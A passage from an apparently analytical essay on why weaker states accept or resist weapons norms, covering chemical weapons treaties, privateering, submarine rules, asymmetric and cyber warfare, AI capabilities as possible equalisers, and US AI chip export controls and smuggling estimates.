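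A weapon can deter even if nobody uses it. Egyptian and Syrian gas may have made Israel more careful, and there is no way to count any attacks it prevented. The Arab delegations were plainly right that Israel would keep its superior weapon, but their claim that gas offset Israel's advantage is much less certain than they made it sound.

The treaty compensated some states more than others for giving up their gas. Suppose a government's gas lowers the yearly risk of an attack by a strong rival from 5% to 4%, and such an attack would do 100 units of damage. The gas then prevents an average of 1 unit of damage a year. If the treaty disarms a neighbour, and so cuts the yearly risk of a gas attack that would do 60 units of damage from 2% to 1%, that is worth 0.6 units. Easier trade is worth another 0.6, so the state gains 0.2 a year by joining. If the only neighbour it fears stays out of the treaty,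 the state gets only the trade benefit and loses 0.4. Egypt is in a similar position because Israel has not ratified the treaty.

### The "poor man's atomic bomb"

American officials often called chemical and biological weapons a poor man's atomic bomb, which implies that states want them because they cannot get nuclear weapons. *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* (Horowitz and Narang, 2014) tested this idea with records of which countries sought or possessed each kind of weapon between 1945 and 2000. It counted 33 countries that had sought chemical weapons and 31 that had possessed them.

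Horowitz and Narang used hazard ratios to estimate how seeking or having one kind of weapon changed the rate at which countries started to seek another. A ratio of 2 means twice the usual rate, and a ratio below 1 means a lower rate. Countries seeking nuclear weapons were more likely to start seeking chemical ones, and countries with chemical weapons were more likely to start seeking nuclear ones. The weapons therefore seemed to be complements at this stage, in that states that wanted one tended to want the other. But countries that already had nuclear weapons almost never started a chemical programme, which Horowitz and Narang took as support for the idea that chemical weapons are a poor man's bomb.

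Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, found a simpler explanation for that last result. Every country in Horowitz and Narang's data that got nuclear weapons already had chemical ones, so none could start seeking chemical weapons afterwards. He also argued that Horowitz and Narang had relied too much on vague American allegations and counted countries that never had a programme. He built a new dataset and ran the same tests on it. The table gives the ratios from the versions of the tests that also allow for wealth, alliances and other influences.

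| Effect on the rate of starting a programme | Horowitz and Narang | Poor Toulabi |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking nuclear weapons, on seeking chemical ones | 4.8 | 3.0 (not significant) |
| Having nuclear weapons, on seeking chemical ones | Almost 0 | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Having chemical weapons, on seeking nuclear ones | 22.9 | 14.2 |
| Belonging to the Chemical Weapons Convention, on seeking chemical weapons | 0.8 (not significant) | 0.09 |

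The new data still support the finding that chemical weapons often come before a nuclear programme, but not the finding that nuclear weapons satisfy the demand for chemical ones. The ratio of 3 for the effect of nuclear ambitions on chemical ones is not statistically significant, but there are too few cases to rule one out. The striking result for the convention also calls for caution, because it covers only 1993 to 2000 and governments that wanted chemical weapons were less likely to join.

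Poor Toulabi then compared the combinations of conditions under which states started and ended programmes. Nuclear-armed enemies played a fairly small part. Enemies with gas or stronger conventional forces mattered more often, as did unrest at home. This gives the equaliser argument some support, though more for rivals with stronger conventional forces than for rivals with nuclear weapons.

### How the label "weapon of the weak" shaped the taboo

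Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), reject the explanation that gas was banned because it was never much use. Military staffs often judged it useful, and in the Second World War the United States did not use it against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, even though it would have been very effective there and Japan posed no threat of retaliating with gas.

The political scientist Richard Price attributes much of the taboo on chemical weapons to luck and to ideas about which states were civilised. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas largely because no such shells existed and the ban seemed unimportant. The ban applied only in wars between states that had signed it, and states could show that they belonged among the civilised powers by helping to regulate warfare. Diplomats later presented the bans of 1922 and 1925 as restatements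 of an existing rule, which made them easier to accept.

Because rejecting gas was associated with being civilised, advanced states found it harder to use gas on each other but had an excuse to use it elsewhere. Italy, which gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, claimed that Ethiopia was unworthy of "the rank of a civilized nation". Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, made the same distinction in 1988 when he defended his country's use of gas: "You are living on a civilized continent." Calling gas a weapon of the weak implied that a respectable state did not need it.

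Arab governments argued that if gas was the poor man's atomic bomb, it belonged in the same class as nuclear weapons, and nobody should demand that poor states give up gas while rich states kept their nuclear weapons. Price thinks this protest strengthened the taboo, because comparing gas with nuclear weapons set it further apart from ordinary arms. In the 1920s an American senator could still defend gas as more humane than bayonets and shrapnel. By the 1980s even Iraq said it supported the general rule against using gas.

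Price (2013), in *taboo or not taboo 2*, made a similar argument about Syria, where both sides denied using gas and the government then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The gas attacks that followed seriously undermine his optimism. A taboo that makes a government lie about using gas has some value, but it did not protect the people Assad's forces attacked.

The label also poorly describes who has used or owned these weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France all had both chemical and nuclear weapons. Dickinson, Arick and Finch (2025), in *How the US and Europe can deter and respond*, expect Russia to keep using chemical weapons in Europe over the next five to ten years.

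Lamberth and Scharre give more weight to the limited military value of gas. This explanation is more compatible with one based on stigma than Price's criticism suggests. Doubts about the usefulness of gas made a ban easier to accept, and the stigma then discouraged armies from training with it, which made it even less useful.

### Why most weak states joined

In 2013 the New Statesman listed only seven states outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Angola, Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan and Syria had not signed it, and Israel and Myanmar had signed but not ratified it. Angola, Myanmar and Syria have since joined. Most members gave up nothing by complying. By the end of the Paris conference, more than 60 states had declared that they had no chemical weapons.

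India is a more useful case because it had something to give up. It had refused the nuclear treaty as discriminatory, but signed the chemical one at the start, declared a stockpile in 1997 and had destroyed it by 2009. The obvious difference is that the Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to every member. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in 2023, and both had far more to destroy than India. Pakistan, whose ambassador had warned about two classes of states, also joined the chemical treaty and not the nuclear one. Equal treatment probably isn't the whole explanation, since by the 1990s both countries could build nuclear weapons and needed chemical ones much less.

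Fear of neighbours gave weak states another reason to join the convention. Kamal pointed out that most wars since 1945 had taken place in the Third World, and most developing regions lacked the mutual deterrence that restrained chemical powers elsewhere. As with the nuclear treaty, a government there could gain more from its neighbour's promise than it lost by making its own. Iran, which had suffered more from gas than any other country since the First World War, ratified in 1997. The convention also provides for help to members attacked with chemical weapons, as Kamal had asked.

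Inspections make a neighbour's promise more believable. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors regularly visit declared sites, and any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. No member used this power in the convention's first 25 years, and routine inspections can miss a great deal, as they did with Syria's hidden bombs. The right to demand an inspection may still discourage some cheating.

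Countries that stay out of the Chemical Weapons Convention also face a trade penalty. Since 2000, members have not been allowed to trade with them in certain chemicals that have both military and civilian uses, such as one used to make both mustard gas and inks. As with the Montreal Protocol, the penalty grows as more countries join. Egypt has still not joined, even though it has factories making pesticides, dyes and inks.

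States probably gave up the equaliser mainly because they doubted its military value and feared their neighbours. Trade rules and stigma made refusal harder, but neither was enough when a government had a strong political reason to stay out. Equal obligations removed the best argument for refusing, except where a state's rival stayed out.

### Privateers in 1856 and 1861

Long before the equaliser argument was made about chemical weapons, the United States made it about privateers, private ships that a government licensed to capture enemy merchant vessels. In 1856 the powers that had just ended the Crimean War abolished privateering in the Declaration of Paris, which also protected neutral trade. Britain had much to gain because it had the largest navy and merchant fleet. The United States had a small navy but plenty of merchant ships it could arm, and its privateers had taken more than a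 thousand British vessels in the War of 1812.

The American secretary of state, William Marcy, declined to join, objecting that the ban on privateers would disarm countries with small navies while Britain's warships could go on capturing merchant ships. He offered to give up privateers if the other powers agreed that warships would also leave private property at sea alone, apart from contraband. Britain was unwilling. Egypt would make the same kind of offer in 1989, in which the weaker state gives up its equaliser if the stronger one gives up the advantage that made it necessary.

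In April 1861 the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, invited shipowners to apply for licences to attack Union ships. The United States was now fighting an opponent with a weaker navy. A week later the new secretary of state, William Seward, instructed American diplomats to offer to join the declaration even without Marcy's condition. Britain and France would agree only if joining did not affect the war already under way, so that they would not have to treat Confederate privateers as pirates. Seward rejected that reservation, and the United States never joined. The Confederate Congress, with the weaker navy, accepted the rules on neutral trade but kept its right to use privateers.

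The American position clearly followed naval strength. Principle also played some part, as American diplomats had wanted to protect private property at sea since a 1785 treaty with Prussia. But in 1863 Congress authorised President Lincoln to license privateers, though he never did.

### Submarines at Washington

At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing submarines. German submarines had come close to cutting off Britain's food supply in 1917, and it had more merchant ships to lose than any other country. France refused. It had reluctantly accepted a battleship tonnage about a third of Britain's, on condition that the conference did not apply the same ratio to lighter, defensive ships. Its delegates defended the submarine as the weapon of a weaker navy and asked for 90,000 tons of them, nearly three times what France had. The conference ended without any limit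 on submarine numbers.

The United States wanted to keep submarines too, even though the conference had just allowed it a battle fleet equal to Britain's, so weakness does not fully explain the opposition. British delegates doubted that France wanted so many submarines only for defence. The submarines could offset the Royal Navy, but they could also sink the merchant ships that carried food to Britain.

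The delegates agreed instead on rules for using submarines, in a separate treaty. A submarine had to warn a merchant ship and make sure its crew was safe before sinking it. As Lamberth and Scharre explain, a submarine that surfaced to do this was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. The rule therefore did not ban submarines, but it removed most of what made them an equaliser. France never ratified the treaty, so neither the submarine rules nor the treaty's clause against poison gas took effect. Price and Tannenwald show, however, that the gas clause became the basis of the Geneva Protocol three years later.

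France accepted similar rules on submarine warfare in 1936, but the main naval powers abandoned them during the Second World War. The United States had entered the First World War partly because Germany sank merchant ships without warning. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it ordered its own submarines to do the same to Japanese merchant ships.

A government's stated principle is therefore a weak guide to what it will do once its position changes. The terms it offers are more informative. Marcy and Egypt each named a concession that would end their refusal, so their rivals could have tested their sincerity by granting it. France made no comparable offer on submarines at Washington.

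### Which AI capabilities could be equalisers

Open-weight models, cheap autonomous drones and AI-assisted hacking are the likeliest candidates, but none fits all four premises well.

| Capability | Does it offset the leader's advantage? | Would a norm take it away? | What would the leader keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | A little, by reducing dependence | Only future releases | Stronger private models and more chips |
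| Cheap autonomous drones | Yes, against expensive tanks and ships | Largely, if members obeyed | Aircraft, missiles and satellites |
| AI-assisted hacking | Perhaps, if the leader relies more on computers | Hardly, because cheating is easy to hide | Better models for attack and defence |

A ban on releasing open-weight models would leave the leaders' private systems untouched, so laggards would again complain about two classes of states. Open weights protect a laggard against losing its foreign supplier, but they do much less to protect it against a stronger rival, which can download the same model and run it on far more chips.

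Cheap drones are more like submarines. A drone costing a few thousand dollars can destroy a tank costing millions. Electronic jamming can break the link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that finds its own target is especially useful against an enemy that is good at jamming. A rule requiring constant human control might take away much of the drone's value without banning it, as the surfacing rule did for submarines. Ukraine, which uses drones against a stronger invader, abstained on the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. But most weak states support a treaty, as most joined the ban on gas.

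Hacking could offset some of a leader's advantage because a country that runs more of its economy on computers gives attackers more targets. But the leader will usually get the best hacking model first, and it has more engineers to repair its own systems. A laggard would also have little need to openly refuse a ban on AI-assisted hacking. It could sign the ban and keep hacking in secret, which is easier than hiding a stockpile of bombs.

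AI differs from poison gas in ways that mostly make states more likely to refuse limits on it. States that gave up chemical weapons could keep their fertiliser and medicine factories, but Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity, and a country that accepted a broad limit on AI would lose much more than a weapon. Gas was of doubtful military value by the time it was banned, while the military value of drones is still growing. Governments also boast about their AI programmes, whereas a century of revulsion has made chemical weapons shameful to own.

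Equal terms would be harder to offer too. The United States and Russia could agree to destroy their poison gas because they had better weapons. Neither the United States nor China thinks it can do without advanced AI. A treaty on autonomous weapons could still treat states more equally if it limited the leading powers' expensive autonomous aircraft and ships as well as cheap drones. If it limited only cheap drones, a weaker state would have the same reason to refuse that Marcy had in 1856.

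## Turning to asymmetric and cyber means

A laggard can follow every AI norm and still compete with the leader in other ways. If a treaty capped the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, a state could obey it and spend its money on missiles, submarines or hackers instead. This is substitution, turning to means that a norm does not cover. Unlike secretly training a model above the cap, substitution can be done openly without breaching the treaty, though it may break other rules, as hacking a hospital would.

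How much substitution weakens a norm depends on the norm's purpose. Suppose a forbidden AI system would have added 40 units to a state's military strength, and the state spends the same money on drones that add 25. If the norm was meant to limit the state's strength, it leaves the state only 15 units weaker than it would have been. If the norm was meant to stop anyone losing control of a frontier model, the substitution does not weaken it, because buying drones does not involve training such a model.

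Whether a norm caused the switch is often hard to tell, because weak states look for cheap ways to fight with or without one. For example, a state that started building missiles ten years before a norm existed was not responding to it. There is better evidence when a state changes course after a norm restricts one of its options, or returns to the restricted weapon whenever it can get it.

### How weaker sides win wars

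France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of about 15,000, then lost it in 1954 despite having nearly 200,000 troops there. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) explains such defeats by unequal stakes. The war was total for the Vietnamese, whose survival was at stake, but limited for France, which they could not invade. The Vietnamese could therefore win without destroying the French army, as long as they avoided fighting on French terms and lasted until French politics turned against the war.

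Mack's clearest case is Algeria. The French army won the Battle of Algiers, but its use of torture there helped turn French opinion against the war, and France gave up within four years. Domestic politics also kept the United States from sending many of its available soldiers to Vietnam, where it had less than 0.25 per cent of its population at the peak of the ground war.

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, objected that strong states often care deeply about distant wars, and that unequal stakes cannot explain why weak sides have won more often over time. He studied wars since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. He measured strength as population multiplied by the size of the armed forces, and halved the stronger side's figure because that side usually has commitments elsewhere.

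His own explanation for the weaker side's victories is that the two sides used different kinds of strategy. A direct strategy targets the enemy's forces, while an indirect one targets the enemy's will to fight, through guerrilla warfare by the weak or systematic attacks on civilians by the strong. The stronger side won 76% of the wars in which both sides took the same approach, but the weaker side won 63% of those in which the approaches differed. Wars with differing approaches lasted 4.86 years on average, compared with 2.69 years for the others.

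The table takes its figures on strategy from his article and its victories by period from Adrien Schu's summary of the later book, the French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013).

| Period | Wars won by the weaker side | Wars with mismatched strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 20.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 34.9% | 16.1% |
| 1950 to the late 1990s | 51.2% | 22.2% |

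Mismatched strategies and victories by weaker sides both became more common, but the mismatches explain little of the rise in victories. In the book's data, a mismatch raises the weaker side's chance of winning from 23% to 64%. Mismatches became about 16 percentage points more common, which should have raised the weaker side's share of victories by only six or seven points, but it rose by 39. Only 22 of the book's 173 wars had mismatched strategies, and weaker sides won about 14 of those, compared with 35 of the matched wars. Schu adds that weaker sides won 7% of matched wars in the early nineteenth century and 32% after 1950, so something else must have been helping them.

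Arreguín-Toft also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong, which inflates the weaker side's record. He gave each war a single strategy code, even when the strategies changed. Souva (2007), in *Arreguín-Toft, Ivan. How the Weak Win Wars*, points out that combatants do not choose strategies at random. Mountains, for example, may both encourage guerrilla warfare and help the guerrillas win.

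Vietnam fits Mack better. By Arreguín-Toft's own account, the communists were losing militarily by 1969, yet the Americans left anyway.

Guerrillas also do much worse against a government that cannot withdraw. Balcells and Kalyvas (2017) found in *Does Warfare Matter?* that incumbents tend to win irregular civil wars, while rebels do better in conventional ones. This is consistent with Mack's argument, because a government fighting at home has as much at stake as the rebels.

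This limits what the theory offers a state that trails in AI. Weaker sides have mostly won by wearing out a foreign power that could withdraw without risking its own survival. If the leading state came to believe that its survival depended on advanced AI, the trailing state could not count on it to lose interest.

### China's "Unrestricted Warfare" and the assassin's mace

Qiao and Wang's *Unrestricted Warfare* (1999) is the best-known text on how a weaker state might fight the United States. Qiao and Wang, two senior colonels in the Chinese army, thought that the Gulf War of 1991 had changed war. They proposed combining military and non-military means, so that hacking or an attack on a country's currency could count as part of a war. Insight's *China’s PLA revives the art of war* (2000) reports that they got the idea during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, when China could do nothing about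 two American aircraft-carrier groups.

Qiao described the book's attitude to rules in an interview quoted by its American translators: "strong countries make the rules while rising ones break them and exploit loopholes". He therefore recommended both substitution (exploiting loopholes) and breach (breaking rules). He also thought that the United States had to follow its own rules or lose the world's trust, so it would be less free than a challenger.

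American readers have sometimes treated the book as China's secret plan, and its English title, *Unrestricted Warfare*, encourages this. *Peaceful Rise through Unrestricted Warfare* (2010) calls the English title somewhat misleading and translates the Chinese one as "War Beyond Rules". The U.S. Embassy in Beijing found the book very abstract, with no concrete prescriptions for strategy or for reorganising the army. An army press published it and the Communist youth league's newspaper praised it, which suggests that some senior people approved of it, though that is far from making it official doctrine.

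In Chinese, "assassin's mace" means a hidden weapon that lets a weaker fighter disable a stronger one. Foreign analysts use the phrase for the weapons China has built to keep American forces away from its coast, such as ballistic missiles that can hit ships and missiles that can destroy satellites. Chinese journalists also apply it to footballers and new products, so its appearance in a military article does not prove that a separate programme exists.

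China's weakness was the main reason for both the book and the weapons. In the 1990s China lacked the money and skill to build aircraft carriers, and no norm stopped it from building them. Western governments had embargoed arms sales to China after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, but Russia sold it fighters, destroyers and submarines.

One norm did make the missile strategy easier. In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. China was not a party to the treaty and built large numbers of them. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that more than 90% of China's land-based missile force would have violated the treaty if China had joined. China was building weapons its rivals had forbidden themselves, which was not substitution because the treaty never applied to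 China. A pacing agreement among the leaders in AI could leave a similar opening for anyone it did not bind.

### Iran's missiles, drones and proxies

Iran gives better evidence that restrictions can change what a weak state builds. Under the Shah it had bought some of the best American aircraft. After the 1979 revolution the United States cut off spare parts and later pressed other countries not to sell Iran arms. When Iraq fired missiles at Iranian cities in the 1980s, Iran had few ways to retaliate. It obtained Scud missiles from Libya, then bought more from North Korea and learned to build its own. It also supported allied armed groups, beginning with Hezbollah in Lebanon, which gave it a way to hurt Israel and the United States without a modern air force.

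Iran still wanted conventional weapons. It bought fighters, tanks and submarines from Moscow around 1990, and American pressure helped to end new sales in 1995. This suggests that the embargo pushed Iran further towards missiles and proxies than weakness alone would have. But Iran could never have matched the American air force, even with free access to the arms market, so it would probably have built some missiles anyway.

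Little of this was pure substitution, because when restrictions on one route led Iran to another, governments restricted that one too. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not mention missiles, but in 2010 the UN Security Council forbade Iran to work on ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and Iran continued. The UN also banned Iran's arms exports from 2007, while Iran was supplying arms to its allies.

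In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) calls the outcome of Iran's 2026 war with the United States a stalemate or a strategic victory for Iran, but denies that drones inherently favour the weaker side. He thinks the American armed forces failed because they relied on a few expensive, crewed weapons. Ukraine expected to make ten million drones in 2026, while the Pentagon planned for 300,000 by 2027. In his view, a large power that built drones on Ukraine's scale and controlled them with AI from big data centres would beat a small one.

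Ferguson's forecast is plausible because drones are made in factories, and large economies have more factories. But no major power has yet fought the war he describes, and he concedes that open models, drone designs and chips are so widespread that many second-tier powers can acquire substantial forces. A weak state may need only enough drones to make an attack too expensive, which is much easier than winning a war.

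### North Korea's hackers

North Korea was training military hackers by the 1990s, according to most accounts, well before the UN first imposed sanctions over its nuclear programme in 2006. Its early targets were mainly South Korean. Cyber operations suited a poor state that could not win a conventional war and had few networks of its own to defend.

Sanctions appear to have changed what North Korea's hackers did. In February 2016 they stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. Over the next two years the Security Council banned most of North Korea's exports, and its recorded exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to under $0.3 billion in 2018. A UN panel later investigated 58 suspected thefts from cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion, or some $430 million a year. That is roughly a sixth of the drop in annual exports. In 2025 the FBI blamed North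 Korea for a single theft of about $1.5 billion.

North Korea therefore began its cyber force in response to weakness, but probably turned to stealing money in response to the sanctions. It had already broken the nuclear norm that those sanctions enforce, so the theft was a substitute for trade, not for nuclear weapons.

### Do cyber operations favour the weak?

The belief that hacking helps weak states has three premises: an attack is cheap compared with a warship, the attacker can deny it, and advanced countries have more to lose because they depend more on computer networks. Perkovich and Levite, in *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, suggest that cyber tools may be uniquely attractive as "power balancers" for those facing technically sophisticated opponents. Gartzke (2013), in *The Myth of Cyberwar*, questioned the third premise, doubting that causing harm over the internet would bring an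 attacker much political gain.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay used the most famous case, Stuxnet, to test the belief that cyber weapons help weak states against strong ones. Stuxnet was a computer worm, discovered in 2010, that damaged the machines Iran used to enrich uranium. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), he concluded that turning a software flaw into physical damage is so complex that cyber weapons slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones.

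In *A Cyber Disagreement*, a 2014 exchange of letters between Lindsay and Kello, Lindsay cited a reported $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, which did not include what American and Israeli intelligence agencies had already spent on people and equipment. The planners of the cyber operation needed years of reconnaissance, and they limited the damage to avoid discovery even though Iran's defences were poor. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) reached a compatible result from the same operation. It found that the attacker's organisational skill mattered a great deal, and that attackers had less of an advantage against physical equipment than against information networks.

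Lucas Kello replied that weaker attackers had already done serious harm. In 2007, cyberattacks disrupted Estonia's banks and government, and a virus later disabled tens of thousands of computers at the world's largest oil company. He thought governments might have held back from worse attacks only because they feared retaliation, as they do with nuclear attacks.

Stuxnet is a single case, and it was unusually demanding because its makers wanted to damage an isolated plant without being noticed. A state that does not mind being noticed can operate with fewer resources. But Lindsay also argued that because cyber operations are poor tools for conquest, states would use them more for spying, piracy and protest. North Korea's later thefts closely fit this prediction. Hacking has given the country money and some ability to cause disruption, but it has not visibly reduced American military superiority.

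### What AI changes for attackers and defenders

AI could weaken Lindsay's argument by replacing scarce experts. The evidence so far comes largely from AI companies, which can see misuse of only their own models.

In January 2025 Google reported that government-linked hackers from several countries were using its Gemini models, with Iranian groups the heaviest users. The models helped the hackers research, translate and write routine code faster, but Google did not find that they had gained new abilities. In August Anthropic described North Koreans who used its Claude models to get and keep remote programming jobs at foreign companies. Some apparently could not write basic code or professional English without help. This is fairly direct evidence that AI lowers the skill needed for fraud, but it does not show the same for sabotage.

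Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, and that the model had done 80% to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attempts succeeded, and the model's output sometimes included false results. China denied involvement. It already had one of the world's strongest cyber forces, so the case shows that AI can save labour for a capable attacker but gives less evidence of what a weak one could do.

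Anthropic's restricted Mythos model could sometimes write a working attack for under $50. That figure isn't comparable to the $300 million that Lindsay cited, because finding a flaw is only one step in an operation like Stuxnet. An attacker must still learn how a particular plant works, get inside and avoid detection. AI can help with those steps too, and Lindsay's argument will weaken as it does.

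The leader's defenders have a head start of about six months over anyone relying on open models. How much that helps depends on how quickly they repair their software. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws. If defenders fix 30% of the remaining flaws each month, about 118 are left when a comparable open model appears six months later. If they fix 5% a month, about 735 are left. A large cloud company may be close to the 30% rate and a small water utility close to the 5% rate.

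AI probably helps weak attackers most against neglected targets, including many in poor countries. A trailing state's hospitals and ministries may be easier to attack than a leading state's. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* notes that smaller states that could not afford to build their own models can now license commercial ones for their armed forces. Licensing narrows the gap with leading states for as long as the supplier allows it.

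### Who has kept the UN's 2015 cyber norms

In 2015, experts from twenty governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace. For example, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful attacks, and they should not harm the teams that respond to computer emergencies. Under the most important norm, states should not damage critical infrastructure in breach of their duties under international law. States can disagree about what those duties forbid, especially in wartime.

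The General Assembly endorsed the norms on 23 December 2015. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. The United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence for the outage. They also blamed Russia for the 2017 NotPetya attack, which spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by an American estimate.

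Weaker states have broken the norms too. American and British officials blamed North Korea for WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017. The attack used a tool leaked from the US National Security Agency. It gives some support to both sides of the Stuxnet dispute, because a weak state needed little effort to use what a strong state had worked hard to build. In 2022 Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran over an attack on its government services. Iran blamed Israel for a 2023 attack that shut most Iranian petrol stations, but Israel has not confirmed involvement.

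Most governments have no known record of such attacks, but many could not carry one out, so they give up nothing by complying. Among states that can, both strong and weak ones have probably broken the norms, and there is no evidence in this record that being behind makes a state more likely to break them. Open conflict with the victim seems to matter more. Governments also deny most operations, so those that hide them well look more compliant in the public record.

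The norm against damaging infrastructure does not clearly forbid preparing to damage it. American agencies have accused Chinese hackers of entering power, water and transport networks so they could disrupt those networks in a war, which China denies. American newspapers reported in 2019 that the United States had placed code in Russia's power grid.

### Fielding AI before it is reliable

A military that fears falling behind may also put AI into service before it works properly. Suppose that using a system now, instead of testing it for another year, would add 10 units to a country's defence if war came that year. It would also add a 5% risk of an accident that does 30 units of damage, so the expected damage is 1.5 units. If the government puts the chance of war at 10%, the expected benefit is only 1 unit and it should wait, but at 20% the expected benefit is 2 units and it should use the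 system now. Fear of a stronger rival raises the government's estimate of the chance of war, whether or not the fear is justified.

In some conditions, race models predict that falling behind makes competitors less careful, but the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han found only weak signs of this. There is even less evidence from real armed forces. Ferguson reports that Ukraine, the weaker side in its war, updates its drones every few weeks, but frequent updates based on reports from the front may make a weapon more reliable. The Belfer Center study group warns that relying too heavily on AI for decisions could start unintended engagements, which is a danger for states that lead in AI as much as for those that trail.

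The clearest official statement of this reasoning comes from the United States, which was ahead in frontier AI at the time. In January 2026, the Pentagon's AI strategy ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment. The United States was far behind Ukraine and China in making drones, so it could fear falling behind in one field while leading in another.

To show that lagging makes military AI less reliable, researchers would need to compare failure rates for similar systems in leading and lagging armed forces, but those forces keep their test results and most of their accidents secret. For now, concern about this risk rests on a sound argument and a few suggestive cases, and there is no good evidence that laggards run it more often than leaders.

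## Evading controls by smuggling, copying and theft

A laggard that finds no good substitute for a forbidden capability can try to get that capability in secret. Such evasion is the typical way of breaking an access norm. Because the capability is still on sale to other customers, an excluded buyer can try to buy it through a middleman, copy it or steal it. Pakistan used all three methods to build its nuclear bomb. The engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from his employer in the Netherlands in the 1970s, Pakistani engineers copied them, and front companies bought the parts in Europe.

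Evasion and sabotage can begin with the same break-in, but an evader wants the capability and can tolerate the leader having it too, while a saboteur wants the leader to lose it and may gain no capability.

### What the American rules forbid

American export law, rather than a treaty, limits China's access to AI chips, and China never accepted that law. It also covers chips made abroad with American technology, including those that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes for Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a steady expansion of the controls since 2022 "in fits and starts", and the last two years included several reversals.

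| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on selling advanced AI chips to China |
| November 2023 | Licence requirement extends to Chinese-owned companies in other countries |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets out worldwide licensing for chips and some model weights |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China |
| May 2025 | Government announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
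| January 2026 | Case-by-case review replaces presumed refusal for the stronger H200 |
| November 2026 | New licences for renting out computing power and for chip sales to five more countries |

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, made the January 2026 change in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An exporter may send China at most half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to American customers. It must also show that American orders will not be delayed, and an American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits.

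Until November, Chinese companies could legally get round the ban by renting computing power, which counted as substitution because the rules did not cover it. A company in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best chips and let a Chinese developer use them over the internet, as long as neither the owner nor its parent company had its headquarters in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a data centre to have a licence if it gives Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The rule exempts systems that recommend products and videos. It also requires licences for most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion.

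The same rule formally withdrew the unenforced control on exporting model weights. Stealing weights is still a crime under other laws.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

The most thorough estimate of smuggled computing power is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which uses H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Indictments and investigative journalism point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that were diverted or went missing by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI also estimated the total. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's computing power, and it is 90% confident that the total is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

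Epoch AI also describes the documented 300,000 as about a quarter of what China obtained legally or made itself, which implies roughly 1.2 million from those sources. Smuggled chips would then be about 19% of the total at the low end of the range and 57% at the high end.

An earlier model by CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000. It also extrapolated from known cases, so the two estimates are not independent. Both could be wrong in the same direction if journalists and prosecutors mostly find the biggest or clumsiest smugglers.

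Trade statistics are a separate way to check for smuggling. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The two countries may classify goods differently or record them at different points on a journey, which could explain part of the $3.2 billion gap but probably not all of it. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combined trade data with Chinese government records and company filings, and identified university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia as likely routes.

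Most of the court cases are unfinished. In October 2025 a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. A much larger case concerns servers from the American company Super Micro. Prosecutors charged its co-founder, who is awaiting trial, in March 2026 and added a Chinese electronics executive to the case on 8 December. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that some of the alleged customers had ties to the Chinese military.

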